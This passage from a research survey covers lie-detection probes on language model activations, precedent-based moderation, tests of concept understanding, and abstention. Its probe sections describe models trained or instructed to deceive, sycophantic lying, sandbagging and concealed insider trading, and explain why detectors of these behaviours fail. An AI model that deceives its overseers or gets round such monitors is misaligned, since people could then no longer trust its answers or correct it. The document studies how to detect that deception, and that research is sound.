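The match between kinds of truth also depends on the model's training. A *base model* has only learned to predict text, while a *chat model* has had further training to act as an assistant. In a separate comparison, probes fitted on kinds of truth other than ethics scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Two Qwen models showed such a drop only with stronger regularisation. Ying and colleagues suggest that the further training moves sycophantic lying away from other falsehoods in the model's representations, which might help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The probes show a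 difference in the representations, but not that it causes the behaviour.

### Other properties that go with truth

Several properties tend to accompany truth in a set of examples, including compliance with instructions and higher likelihood as text. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that many probes missed false statements by characters who contradict known facts. To find out why, the researchers built test sets in which truth conflicted with the likelihood of the text, the character's stated belief and the instructions.

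Another possibility is that a probe fitted on correct and incorrect answers detects the model's own judgement of an answer rather than whether the answer is correct. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, collected answers where the model's judgement conflicted with the facts. When the model was highly confident, the probes often ranked wrong answers that it judged correct above right answers that it judged wrong. Such a probe works when the model's judgement is right, but it fails on the model's confident mistakes, which people would most like it to catch.

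The wording of an example may also reveal its label. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on only the wording of statements, without the model's activity, and compared them with published truth probes on two Llama-2 models. Trained on statements comparing the sizes of numbers and tested on Spanish translations, the wording classifier got 49 percent right and both probes got 97 percent. This is good evidence that the probes had found more than wording.

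Probes fitted only on "larger than" statements gave very different results when tested on "smaller than" statements. The smaller model's probe got 7 percent right, the larger model's got 55 percent, and the wording classifier got none. Presumably, a high first number makes a "larger than" statement likely to be true and a "smaller than" statement likely to be false. When a probe is fitted on both types of statement, the size of the first number no longer indicates whether a statement is true.

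### When two labels agree on every example

In these studies, the truth labels usually match the competing labels, but not always. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) examines what it calls *perfect aliasing*, the extreme case in which two labels agree on every example used to fit the probe.

The experiment is a small game. The prompt tells a model a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. A speaker who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the bit. The task is to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite:

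| Speaker | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

The model replies with one letter. The prompt changes what the letters mean on every trial, so the letter alone doesn't reveal the bit. The probe reads the model's activity just before the reply.

Suppose a researcher fits a truth probe on ally trials only. In each of these trials, the secret bit equals the prescribed answer, so a probe for the prescribed answer would be fitted to exactly the same data. The two probes would have the same direction and give the same score $s$ to any given new trial. The researcher therefore cannot tell from further ally trials which of the two properties the probe has learned.

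On rival trials, the labels are opposites. Let $x_1$ be a random rival trial where the secret bit is 1 and $x_0$ one where it is 0. Counting ties as half, the probe's AUROC for truth is

$$A_{\text{truth}} = P\big(s(x_1) > s(x_0)\big) + \tfrac12 P\big(s(x_1)=s(x_0)\big)$$

For the prescribed answer, the trials with bit 0 are the positive ones, so

$$A_{\text{prescribed}} = P\big(s(x_0) > s(x_1)\big) + \tfrac12 P\big(s(x_1)=s(x_0)\big)$$

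One of the two scores is higher or they are equal, so these probabilities add up to 1:

$$A_{\text{truth}} + A_{\text{prescribed}} = 1$$

A score of 0.1 for truth is therefore a score of 0.9 for the prescribed answer. The probe may have been tracking the prescribed answer all along, so it could be a mistake to conclude from the 0.1 alone that the model had stopped representing the truth.

Jayabahu trained some models on the game by rewarding the right behaviour and prompted others to deceive rivals. The table compares last-layer probes fitted on ally trials alone with those fitted on both ally and rival trials. Both AUROC columns measure how well the probes rank new rival trials by the secret bit.

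| Model | False answers to rivals | Fitted on ally trials | Fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, but gave every rival the same bit | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded, but gave every rival the same bit | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

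In the first three rows, the ally-fitted probes ranked rival trials almost perfectly in reverse. In the last two, they ranked them mostly correctly. The ally trials fit both readings in all of these rows, and which one the probe matched depended on the model and the layer. On Gemma, the ally-fitted probe worked at earlier layers and reversed the ranking only at later ones.

The 1.000 in the last column shows that the secret bit was still recoverable from the model's activity. The evidence goes little further than that, for several reasons:

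- The game is very simple. The model gives a one-token answer, and nobody has tested the method on long deceptive replies.
- The prompt states the secret bit, so the probe may be reading a retained copy of the prompt and not anything the model worked out.
- The probes fitted on both kinds of trial had about 700 examples, and the others had about 350. Jayabahu did not compare them with equal amounts of data.
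- Jayabahu didn't keep the mixed probes' scores on new ally trials, so the results do not establish that a single probe works for both speakers.

Jayabahu partly addressed the copying problem with a version in which the model must infer the bit by comparing two quantities. In Gemma-2-9B, a mixed probe read a stated bit by layer 4, but it stayed at chance on an inferred bit through layer 16 and only later reached 1.000. This delay is evidence against simple copying. However, the model in that test was following an instruction to deceive. Three attempts to train a model by reward on the inferred version all failed to produce one that treated allies and rivals differently.

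### Measuring how often two labels agree

Outside such a game, two labels usually agree on most examples but not all. Researchers often fit deception probes by showing a model the same material under an honest instruction and a dishonest one. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that probes built from these *instruction pairs* scored above 0.96 on tests such as concealing insider trading. But people want to know whether the model lied, and the labels only record which instruction it received.

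Jayabahu gives a formula for how often the two agree when half the trials use each instruction and every trial has a true and a false answer. Let $d_h$ be the share of honest-instruction trials where the model lies, and $d_d$ the share of dishonest-instruction trials where it lies. In the honest half, the labels agree when the model doesn't lie. In the dishonest half, they agree when it does. The rate of agreement is therefore

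$$\tfrac12\big[(1-d_h)+d_d\big]$$

Gemma-2-9B lied to rivals 89 percent of the time under a mild instruction to deceive them, and never under the honest instruction. Labels based on the instruction therefore agreed with labels based on whether the model lied on (1 + 0.89)/2, or 94.5 percent, of rival trials. Under a stronger instruction to deceive, the model always lied, so the labels agreed on every trial, and more trials of the same kind could not have separated them. At 95 percent agreement, a researcher needs about 500 trials to expect 25 on which the labels differ. Researchers can measure agreement before they fit any probe, because it requires only the model's answers.

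### Frozen and refitted probes

Researchers often compare probes across prompts or versions of a model. They can *refit* a probe for each condition on that condition's own labelled cases, or *freeze* one probe and use it for every condition. Jayabahu compared the two methods on Llama-3.1-8B, using 15 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. Jayabahu fitted the frozen probe on one wording and tested it on the other 14.

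On rival trials, the frozen probe had AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000, while probes refitted on ally trials for each wording ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. The refitted scores alone would suggest that some wordings reverse how the model represents the truth. For one wording, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986, although both classified every new ally trial correctly. Another wording led the model to lie to rivals about as often (80.3 percent, compared with 80.5 percent for the first), and its refitted probe scored 0.998.

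When a few hundred cases are each described by thousands of numbers, many directions can separate them, and a small change in the cases can lead the fitting program to a different one. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that probes fitted by least squares without regularisation put much of their weight on directions in which the activity barely varies and which the network doesn't use. Regularisation reduces this problem but doesn't guarantee that the probe will find a direction the network uses. The choice of reference cases can matter even more. Jayabahu cites a result from *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, in which the choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6 percent of the variation in AUROC among about 2,000 probes tested on the same data.

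Freezing a probe isn't always better than refitting it. When Jayabahu fitted mixed probes on the stated bit, froze them and tested them on the inferred bit, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282 in one Gemma model, where refitted probes reached 1.000. Testing a frozen probe shows whether the original direction still works, while refitting shows whether some direction can be found from the new cases. A researcher who reports only one of these results can easily mistake a change in the probe for a change in the model.

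### Three explanations for failure

A probe that fails on new cases may have been fitted on *poorly chosen cases*, in which the intended category always occurs with something else. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) fitted a probe on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) and tested it on the other two. It scored 1.000 every time. But every lie came from a prompt that set up a fiction game, and every honest answer from a short, direct question. Nyoma acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the prompt. Checking this would take lies from a different kind of prompt, since the change of subject left the kind of prompt the same.

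Alternatively, the model may have *several related directions* instead of one. Ying and colleagues found evidence of this by fitting a probe on all their domains, subtracting its direction from the representations (as in the colour experiments that suppressed red), and repeating. The first general direction classified 85 to 100 percent of cases correctly, depending on the domain. After removing the general directions, they still found directions that worked well in one domain and were close to chance in the others. A probe fitted on one domain may use both kinds of direction, so it can be accurate there and fail elsewhere even when all its labels are correct.

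The direction that predicts best across domains also may not be one the model uses. When the researchers added directions to the activity of a smaller Llama model, most of the domain-specific ones slightly raised its preference for correct answers to factual questions, while the general direction slightly lowered it.

The remaining explanation is that the model has *no matching category*, at least in the part being probed. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that early layers mainly distinguish affirmative from negated sentences. At layer 7, a direction that reverses with negation explained about 38 percent of the truth-related variation, while one that works for both kinds of sentence explained about 10 percent. The general direction overtook it only in the middle layers. The same problem can affect single facts. If a model has learned a falsehood, its activity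 may contain nothing that marks the statement as false. The closest category may be what the model treats as true, which Lu's probes often tracked.

When a probe fails on some kind of case, researchers can narrow down the cause by fitting a new probe on labelled cases of that kind. If the new probe works and a classifier given only the wording does not, the model has the information, and the original cases or the choice of direction caused the failure. If the new probe also fails, the model may lack the category, or the information might be in another layer or in a form that a single direction cannot capture.

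Deception tests also need to check that the model holds the belief it denies. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers trained models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. The models reasoned openly about it in their working notes but denied it in their answers. According to Al Zami and colleagues, that study found that many earlier models trained to lie did not have the belief they were supposed to deny, so a probe had nothing to detect. Detectors based on internal activity also did much worse on the new models, whose notes confirmed the belief, so a missing belief cannot explain those failures.

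Newer and larger models may have more usable categories. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested probes for sabotage and deception and found that almost every probe improved with model size in two model families. Most had an AUROC above 0.90 on the largest models. These scores are encouraging, but even with a high AUROC on one collection of tests, we don't know which other interpretations of the category those tests could have detected.

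### Adding cases and restricting directions

When the reference examples are the problem, the obvious fix is to add different ones. Al Zami and colleagues found that a probe fitted on one dataset of lies had an average AUROC of 0.732 on other datasets, while a probe fitted on all the datasets except the one being tested averaged 0.850. Variety helped even with lies the probe had not seen. But this approach requires labelled lies of many kinds, and Ying and colleagues warn that a broadly trained probe may still miss a new kind.

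Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, kept the same cases and restricted the directions a probe could use. They fitted probes on role-play lies by Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on a model concealing insider trading and on *sandbagging*, which is deliberately performing worse than one can. They broke the model's activity down into 100 *principal components*, the directions in which it varied most across the role-play cases. They first searched for the best few components using labelled examples from the new tests, so those results show only what was possible. In a more realistic method, a language model read the examples at both ends of each component and judged whether the contrast between them would carry over to other situations. The table gives the AUROCs.

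| Test | All directions | Components chosen by the language model | Best-case search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealing insider trading | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The best-case results show that the role-play cases contained enough information to fit a much better probe. The ordinary probe had relied on components that represented role-play more than deception. The language model's judgement added some general knowledge of what deception involves, an inductive bias that the labels lacked. This helped a great deal with insider trading but only a little with sandbagging. The study used one model and one source of reference cases, so the method needs wider testing.

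### Directions from role-play

Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, chose their directions without any labelled lies. They had a model play eight deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker. They averaged its activity for each role and used the main differences between the roles as coordinates. In models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, probes limited to three of these *persona coordinates* usually transferred better between datasets than ordinary probes.

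Al Zami and colleagues tested the idea on four larger models and added ten roles about admitting or denying knowledge. They used the difference between the average deceptive role and the average honest role as a single direction. On Llama-3.3-70B, this direction had an average AUROC of 0.916 across datasets, compared with 0.732 for ordinary probes. It also did better than the probes on Mistral and Gemma models, but it did worse on Qwen, at 0.453 compared with 0.559. Getting Qwen to stay in its roles more reliably did not improve the result. More varied role-play questions didn't help on Llama, where adding 30 of them typically gave an average AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.904 for adding 30 questions much like the original 30. Variety is useful when it breaks a link between the intended category and something else, and these questions evidently didn't break the link that mattered.

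The researchers found that the wording of the replies was a likely cause. In one dataset, the model denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions, and most of its lies are such denials. The researchers isolated the replies that said only "I do not know the answer." On Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. With the wording identical, the persona direction scored 0.721, within the range of random directions (up to 0.733), so on the lies in this dataset it had mainly been detecting denials.

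Al Zami and colleagues looked for knowledge itself by building a direction from 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could. They put the same denial after every question, so the wording of the reply could not separate the two groups. This direction scored 0.793 on Llama's identical replies and 0.840 on Mistral's, both above the random range. Its score was barely above that range on Qwen and within it on Gemma, where they had only 34 lies to test.

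Although these cases were carefully matched, a classifier that saw only the questions could tell the two groups apart 95 percent of the time, so the direction might partly reflect what the questions were about. A second set of more closely matched questions reduced that figure to 86 percent and produced almost the same direction. This makes the subject of the questions a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

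## Giving language models decided cases as precedents

Precedents are decided cases that people write out for a language model to consult. Unlike fitting a probe, using precedents doesn't require reading the model's internal activity.

This approach is mainly for concepts that people dispute, such as harm or fairness. People often disagree about whether a joke is harmful, for example, but may still agree, for different reasons, on what to do about a particular joke.

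### Building a collection of cases

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, propose a way to build such a collection. They worked through parts of it for people who ask an AI system for legal advice:

1. **Collect seed cases.** The researchers gathered 33 questions, many from the Reddit forum r/legaladvice. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data and runs ads asks what its legal strategy should be.
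2. **Find the dimensions that matter.** In six workshops, 20 legal experts considered seed cases and five kinds of reply, ranging from a content warning to a specific answer with facts. They discussed which replies were appropriate and what their choice depended on. For the game company, it depended on things like where the company operates, whether any users are minors and whether the advertisers also collect data.
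3. **Generate variants.** GPT-4 rewrites a seed case along one dimension. For the advertisers, it wrote one version in which they collect no data, one in which they keep what they collect, and one in which they share it with the company.
4. **Gather judgments.** Members of the public rate each kind of reply from 1 to 5 for how appropriate it is, how likely it is to harm them, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same question. They can also correct variants that make no sense.

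If people's judgments change between two versions of a case that differ in only one respect, that respect probably matters. A random collection of cases rarely provides such a comparison. But the number of cases grows quickly. Changing one dimension at a time, with five dimensions and three variants of each, produces 495 variants from 33 seed cases. Varying the dimensions in combination would produce $3^5 = 243$ versions of each seed case, or 8,019 in total. The smaller set can miss combinations that matter, such as a kind of data sale that people accept unless the users are minors.

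Feng and colleagues proposed this as a process and did not test whether a model makes better decisions with the resulting cases.

### Deciding by precedent

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, a paper they first circulated in 2023, did test decisions based on precedents. Their method has three steps:

1. **Retrieve.** A program compares the representation of the new case with those of past cases and finds the 15 most similar.
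2. **Select.** A person or a language model marks each of the 15 as a precedent or as not applicable.
3. **Decide.** The program adopts the most common decision among the selected precedents. If there is a tie, it follows the closest precedent among the tied decisions.

Suppose a person judging a comment selects five of the 15 precedents. If moderators removed three of those five earlier comments and kept two, the program removes the new one. If the person rejects all 15, the program follows the closest one, even though the person has just said it doesn't apply. Referring the comment to a moderator would be more sensible.

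The method resembles the exemplar rule, except that the similarity function only selects candidates, and a person or a language model then judges which similarities matter.

Chen and Zhang tested the method on two tasks. In the first, 35 Reddit users decided whether to keep or remove comments from one of three communities, and the right answer was what the moderators had done. In the second, 60 crowd workers rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. Some had seen toxic posts but never been the target of one, and the others had also been targets. The right answer was the average rating from earlier raters in the same group, rounded to a whole number. OpenAI's gpt-4-turbo-preview also did both tasks.

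For comparison, other participants and the same model judged comments by the communities' published guidelines and posts by a list of signs of toxicity. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the decisions were with precedents than with these written rules.

| Whose decisions to match | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| r/Coronavirus moderators | +23.3 | +23.9 |
| r/Games moderators | +16.0 | +32.9 |
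| r/AmItheAsshole moderators | +3.3 (not significant) | +10.6 (not significant) |
| Raters who had seen toxic posts | +16.7 | +23.6 |
| Raters who had seen and been targets of toxic posts | +19.1 | +20.8 |

The gains are large, but some are based on very few cases. For example, people judged only one batch of ten comments from r/Coronavirus. Chen and Zhang suggest that precedents helped less on r/AmItheAsshole because its moderators are lenient even about ambiguous comments.

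After selecting precedents, the participants also gave their own final decision, which could differ from the result of the vote. In the four groups where the vote did better than rules, these free decisions did not differ significantly from decisions based on rules, so reading 15 similar cases apparently did little for people's accuracy there. The improvement came from replacing their verdict with the vote of the cases they had selected. On r/AmItheAsshole, the free decisions, rather than the vote, were significantly better than rules, by 20 points. Chen and Zhang did not test free decisions by the language model because the precedents would not all fit into its prompt.

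The comparison also gave precedents one advantage, because they included ratings from each participant's own group, while both groups of toxicity raters worked from the same list of rules. Part of the gain may therefore come from information about the group, which a rule written for that group could also have supplied. The precedents and the new cases were random samples from the same datasets, so the experiment tested agreement on new ordinary cases but not on unfamiliar ones.

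The model was also shown how moderators had decided each earlier comment before it judged whether that comment was relevant, so it could select precedents that supported a verdict it was already likely to give. The model is several generations old, and current models may gain less from precedents if they are better at applying written rules, or more if they are better at selecting relevant cases.

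### When an earlier decision binds a later one

In Chen and Zhang's method, precedents are "binding" in that their vote determines the outcome. Legal theorists have a stricter account of which new cases an earlier decision settles. The philosopher John Horty developed a version based on *factors*, facts that each favour one side. In the simplest form of his account, an earlier decision binds a new case if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won the earlier one.

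Let $P$ be the factors that favoured the winning side in the earlier case and $D$ the factors that favoured the losing side. Let $P'$ and $D'$ be the factors on the same two sides in the new case. The earlier decision binds the new case if

$$P \subseteq P' \quad\text{and}\quad D' \subseteq D$$

In words, the new case has every factor that favoured the winner and no new factor that favours the loser.

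Suppose moderators consider three factors when they decide whether to remove a post. A threat and someone's home address each count in favour of removal, while the author quoting the material to condemn it counts against. In the earlier case, all three factors were present, and the moderators removed the post.

| Post | Threat | Home address | Quoted to condemn it | What the earlier decision settles |
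|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier case | Yes | Yes | Yes | Removed |
| A | Yes | Yes | No | Remove |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | Open |
| C | Yes | No | Yes | Open |

Post A has the same factors for removal and none against, so keeping it would contradict the earlier decision. Posts B and C each lack a factor that may have been essential. The earlier decision settles only two of the eight possible combinations of the three factors, its own and post A's.

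A collection of decisions settles more cases if it records the moderators' reasons as well as the outcomes. If they removed the earlier post because it gave a home address, that factor alone was enough to outweigh the quotation. In Horty's fuller account, the set $P$ in the formula then contains only the factors in the stated reason. The decision now also binds post B and settles all four combinations that include a home address, but post C remains open.

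This theory needs assumptions that the cases do not supply. It assumes that a factor always favours the same side, which is an inductive bias, and somebody must choose the factors. A person or a model must also judge whether each factor is present, and it can be hard to tell whether an author is quoting a threat to condemn it or to spread it. Similarity between representations doesn't follow the theory's logic. If Post A differs from the earlier post in subject and wording, a program that searches by similarity might not retrieve the precedent that settles it.

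A court can avoid following a precedent in two ways, one of which is to *distinguish* it by pointing to a relevant difference. For instance, if a new post gives an address that its owner has already published, that is a new factor against removal, so the earlier decision doesn't bind the new case. Chen and Zhang's second step allows for this by letting people mark a retrieved case as not applicable.

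Courts can also *overrule* a precedent, rejecting the earlier decision itself. Chen and Zhang's method has no step for this because it treats every past decision as correct, even though they note that a community's norms change as its membership does. Even decisions that seem secure may not last. In 1993, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein listed *Roe v. Wade*, the American abortion ruling, among the fixed points of legal reasoning, and the Supreme Court overruled it in 2022. A collection of precedents for an AI system needs a way to remove decisions and someone with the authority to do so.

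### Combining rules with cases

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that rules in ordinary language have an *open texture*, meaning that they clearly apply to some cases but are uncertain at the edges. A rule against vehicles in a park clearly excludes cars, but it doesn't settle whether children may ride toy cars there. Hart thought no drafter could remove this uncertainty, because people can't foresee every situation and don't know in advance what they would want in all of them. Judges have to choose in uncertain cases, and their decisions gradually make the rule more definite.

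Hart did not think examples could replace rules. In his example, a father takes off his hat as he enters a church to show his son how to behave, and the boy has to guess which parts of the action to copy. A classifier trained on pictures of wolves in snow has the same problem, because the pictures don't show whether the label refers to the wolf or the snow.

Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that AI developers need both. He begins with *Constitutional AI*, a method from the AI company Anthropic in which a model learns from feedback based on written principles. In one experiment, the company's researchers reduced the principles to roughly "do what is good for humanity." The resulting model detected harmfulness better than one trained on human ratings. But the researchers warned that such a principle leaves the model to interpret it, and that the interpretation depends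 on the training data in ways that are hard to predict.

Cases make a principle more specific, but Caputo sees a problem with them too. As Sunstein pointed out, any two cases are alike and different in countless ways, so a model still has to learn which similarities matter. Feng and colleagues relied on experts to judge this. Caputo objects that relying on experts excludes everyone else's views, and that covering nearly every possibility with cases would be impractical.

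His solution draws on Ronald Dworkin, who thought that judges should first discard the interpretations that do not fit past decisions and then choose the one that puts the law in its best moral light. Cases eliminate some of the rival readings, and principles help to choose among the rest. Caputo suggests the following procedure:

1. Members of the public choose principles, such as fairness.
2. A language model generates cases to which the principles might apply, including unclear ones.
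3. People decide the cases and explain their decisions.
4. When people who chose different principles reach the same decision, the case becomes a fixed point for later decisions.

Sunstein calls this kind of agreement *incompletely theorized*. One person might want to remove the post with the home address to protect privacy and another to prevent violence. They can both accept the decision as a precedent without settling which principle matters more.

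The argument for combining the two is convincing because each supplies something the other lacks. Caputo's objection to experts is weaker. If a language model generates the cases, its own tendencies influence which dimensions vary, and those tendencies are harder to inspect than a list experts drew up in a workshop. Principles may also not determine which reading is right when people disagree about what the principles require. Dworkin conceded that judges ultimately rely on their own conception of the law. Caputo, who has since begun working with the researchers behind *Case Repositories*, presents the combination as a proposal that still needs to be tested in experiments.

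AI developers have already combined rules and examples to some extent. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, first appeared in 2024. Many of its rules came with sample requests, each with a better and a worse reply. Anthropic's 2023 constitution was a list of principles, some based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The much longer constitution that replaced it in January 2026 explains the company's reasons. Examples in documents like these resemble the illustrations a drafter attaches to a statute. The developer writes them along with the rule, whereas a court's precedents come from disputes the drafter did not choose.

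### Testing whether a model has grasped a concept

People who give a model rules or cases need to check that it has understood them. Teachers check a student's understanding with a few questions. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that this works because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways.

They call a set of questions a *keystone* if no person could answer all of them correctly while misunderstanding the concept. Let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation of a concept and $\mathcal{F}_h$ the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone $S$ is a smallest set of questions for which

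$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and }\ f(x) = f^*(x)\ \text{for every } x \in S \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f = f^*$$

Suppose people define a haiku as three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, and the only mistake anyone makes is thinking the pattern is 5-8-5. Asking whether a single 5-7-5 poem is a haiku would then be enough to test a person, because anyone who said yes would have the right pattern. But a model might accept any three-line poem with 17 syllables. It would pass the test and correctly reject a 5-8-5 poem, but it would also accept a 6-6-5 poem. The test's designers had no reason to check for this misunderstanding, because no person has it. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

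To look for it, they used a correct definition as the keystone. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2 percent of the definitions were correct. The models then had to classify examples of the concepts, write examples that met given constraints, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit the concept. The table shows how often models failed on concepts they had defined correctly. The paper doubles the classification error rates so that random guessing scores 1, but the table gives the undoubled rates.

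| Model | Classifying | Writing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven models | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

GPT-4o once correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to produce the required rhyme, and then correctly said that its words did not rhyme. The researchers tested for such contradictions by having models produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then classify it in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32 percent of the time, while o3-mini, a model trained to reason before it answers, did so only 1.5 percent of the time. But in another test, where models wrote right and wrong answers to questions and then graded them, o3-mini's grades were inconsistent with its answers 33 percent of the time.

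*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the study has no human comparison group and that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. It also argues that doubling the error rates makes them look worse. The post halves the rates to correct for this, but it mistakenly includes the rates for writing and editing, which the researchers had not doubled.

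Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They simulated stricter keystones that required correct classifications as well as a definition, but this only modestly improved the models' performance on further questions. The study had no human comparison, so it can't establish that people would not make the same mistakes. But it does show that a correct definition was poor evidence of correct use for these models. A model may therefore be able to explain a precedent correctly and still misapply it.

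The seven models are now old. Later studies have found related problems, although none repeated the same test. *CORE* (2025) reports that after models failed a mathematics exercise, they could usually describe the concept behind it correctly. *KLEAR* (2026) compared questions in Korean that required the same knowledge but different amounts of application. None of the eight models did better at the most demanding level than at the one below it. Giving the models statements about how to apply the knowledge raised their accuracy at the most demanding level by 2.9 to 15.3 points. Reasons attached to a precedent might help in a similar way.

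More capable models can also misread a text because they know so much. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models could recognize altered definitions of technical terms as incorrect. One definition described a backup component that takes over after a failure, but omitted the original's condition that the failure be "in a primary element." Reasoning versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 both accepted it. GPT-5.2's reasoning supplied the missing condition without treating its absence as an error. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted an altered definition that at least one model without reasoning correctly rejected. A model that fills gaps this way could apply a badly written rule as its author intended, but it could also add a condition the author never meant without reporting that anything was missing.

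### Whose judgments count

All of these methods need people to decide the reference cases, and for disputed concepts the choice of people can change the answers. In the toxicity data that Chen and Zhang used, people who had often seen toxic posts tended to give lower ratings, while those who had been targets of such posts tended to give higher ones.

A common solution is to average the ratings, but this discards how much the raters disagreed. Suppose ten people all rate one post 3 out of 5 for toxicity. Five of them rate another post 1, and the other five rate it 5. Both posts average 3. A filter that removes posts that average 4 or more would keep both, even though half the raters gave the second post the highest toxicity rating. If the collection stores only averages, a model can't learn from it that the second post is disputed.

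Chen and Zhang avoid some of this by using separate precedents for each group, but still average within each one. Someone also has to choose the groups. Chen and Zhang had planned to include a group of people who had neither seen toxic posts nor been targets of them, but dropped it because none of the crowd workers they screened belonged to it.

Voting on principles has a similar problem. Anthropic had about 1,000 people propose and vote on principles for a model and turned the results into a constitution with 75 principles. The participants fell into two groups that disagreed about, for example, whether AI should put the common good before individual preferences. Caputo points out that the majority's principles would govern the model for everyone, including users who voted against them. Cases may reduce this disagreement, since people can agree on a decision without agreeing on a principle,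 but cases won't remove it where people want different outcomes.

Another option is to keep all the individual judgments and decide later how to combine them. *Jury Learning*, a method that Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, predicts how individual raters would label a new case and lets the system's operator choose which kinds of people sit on a simulated jury. An operator could, for example, give more seats to people who are usually the targets of the kind of post being judged. Someone still has to choose whose judgments count, but the method makes that choice visible.

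The same question arises with moderators' decisions as with ratings. Moderators make mistakes, and Chen and Zhang cite research showing that moderators' decisions do not always match what users expect, even where the community has written guidelines. A system that learns from those decisions may learn the category "comments that these moderators remove", much as a learner in the number game may learn "numbers that this teacher calls prime". That may be the intended category if the community has given its moderators the authority to decide. But if moderators are supposed to apply a standard that the community shares, their mistakes become precedents too.

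## Deciding cases unlike any reference

A moderator who finds no suitable precedent can think again about the new post or ask a colleague. An ordinary classifier puts every input into one of its categories, even when the input resembles none of its reference cases. Engineers can instead design a system to *abstain* (give no answer) or to ask a person. They can also have it keep several interpretations of the category and look for an action that suits all of them.

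If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as asking, a system should guess whenever its chance of being wrong is below 10 percent. But its estimate of that chance depends on its assumptions. In the number game, the chance that 21 belonged was either 7 or 99 percent, depending on who chose the examples. A system that followed the 10 percent rule would answer "no" at 7 percent and "yes" at 99 percent, without asking anyone in either case.

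Abstaining isn't free either. A harmful post stays up while a filter withholds judgement, and a self-driving car keeps moving.

### Abstaining when no reference is close

The exemplar rule's probability is a poor indicator of whether a case is unfamiliar, because it only compares the categories with each other. Suppose a new mushroom lies at distance 3 from the edible reference and 4 from the poisonous one, with $c = 5$. Its similarities are $e^{-15}$ and $e^{-20}$, both practically zero. But the first is $e^5$, or about 148, times the second, so the rule gives a 99.3 percent probability that the mushroom is edible.

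*Distance-based abstention* lets the program answer only if the nearest reference case is within a set distance of the new one, say 0.5. With this limit, the program would reject the distant mushroom but accept the earlier one that had the edible mushroom's shape and the poisonous one's colour. That mushroom was within 0.35 of a reference whether most of the weight was on shape or on colour, so the program would answer either way, and the weights would determine its answer.

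A distance limit can therefore detect only the differences that the similarity function counts. A stricter limit makes the program abstain more often on ordinary cases, and still doesn't help if the function gives almost no weight to the difference that matters. An image network's representations can be badly organised. Google DeepMind (2025) published a two-dimensional plot of one vision model's representations in which animals, food and furniture were mixed together. The model may be better organised than it looks, because a flat plot can hide separations in other dimensions, but closeness in such a space is weak evidence that two things are alike.

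### Answering only where every reading agrees

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets a stricter standard. The learner may reply "I don't know" to a case, after which it sees the right answer, but it can do this only a limited number of times, and any other answer it gives must be accurate. Alignment researchers use the term *inductive ambiguity identification* for the general problem of noticing when the labels don't settle a case.

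When the list of possible readings is finite and the labels contain no errors, a simple method meets the standard. The learner keeps every reading that fits the labels so far. If those readings all imply the same label for a new case, the learner gives that label. If they imply different labels, it requests the correct label and discards the readings that conflict with it.

Take three readings that fit the teacher's seven answers in the number game, and suppose the teacher means the odd numbers from 3 to 19.

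| New number | "Odd" | "Odd from 3 to 19" | "Prime from 3 to 19" | What the learner does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Answers yes |
| 9 | Yes | Yes | No | Asks, hears yes and discards "prime from 3 to 19" |
| 8 | No | No | Discarded | Answers no |
| 21 | Yes | No | Discarded | Asks, hears no and discards "odd" |
| 23 | Discarded | No | Discarded | Answers no |

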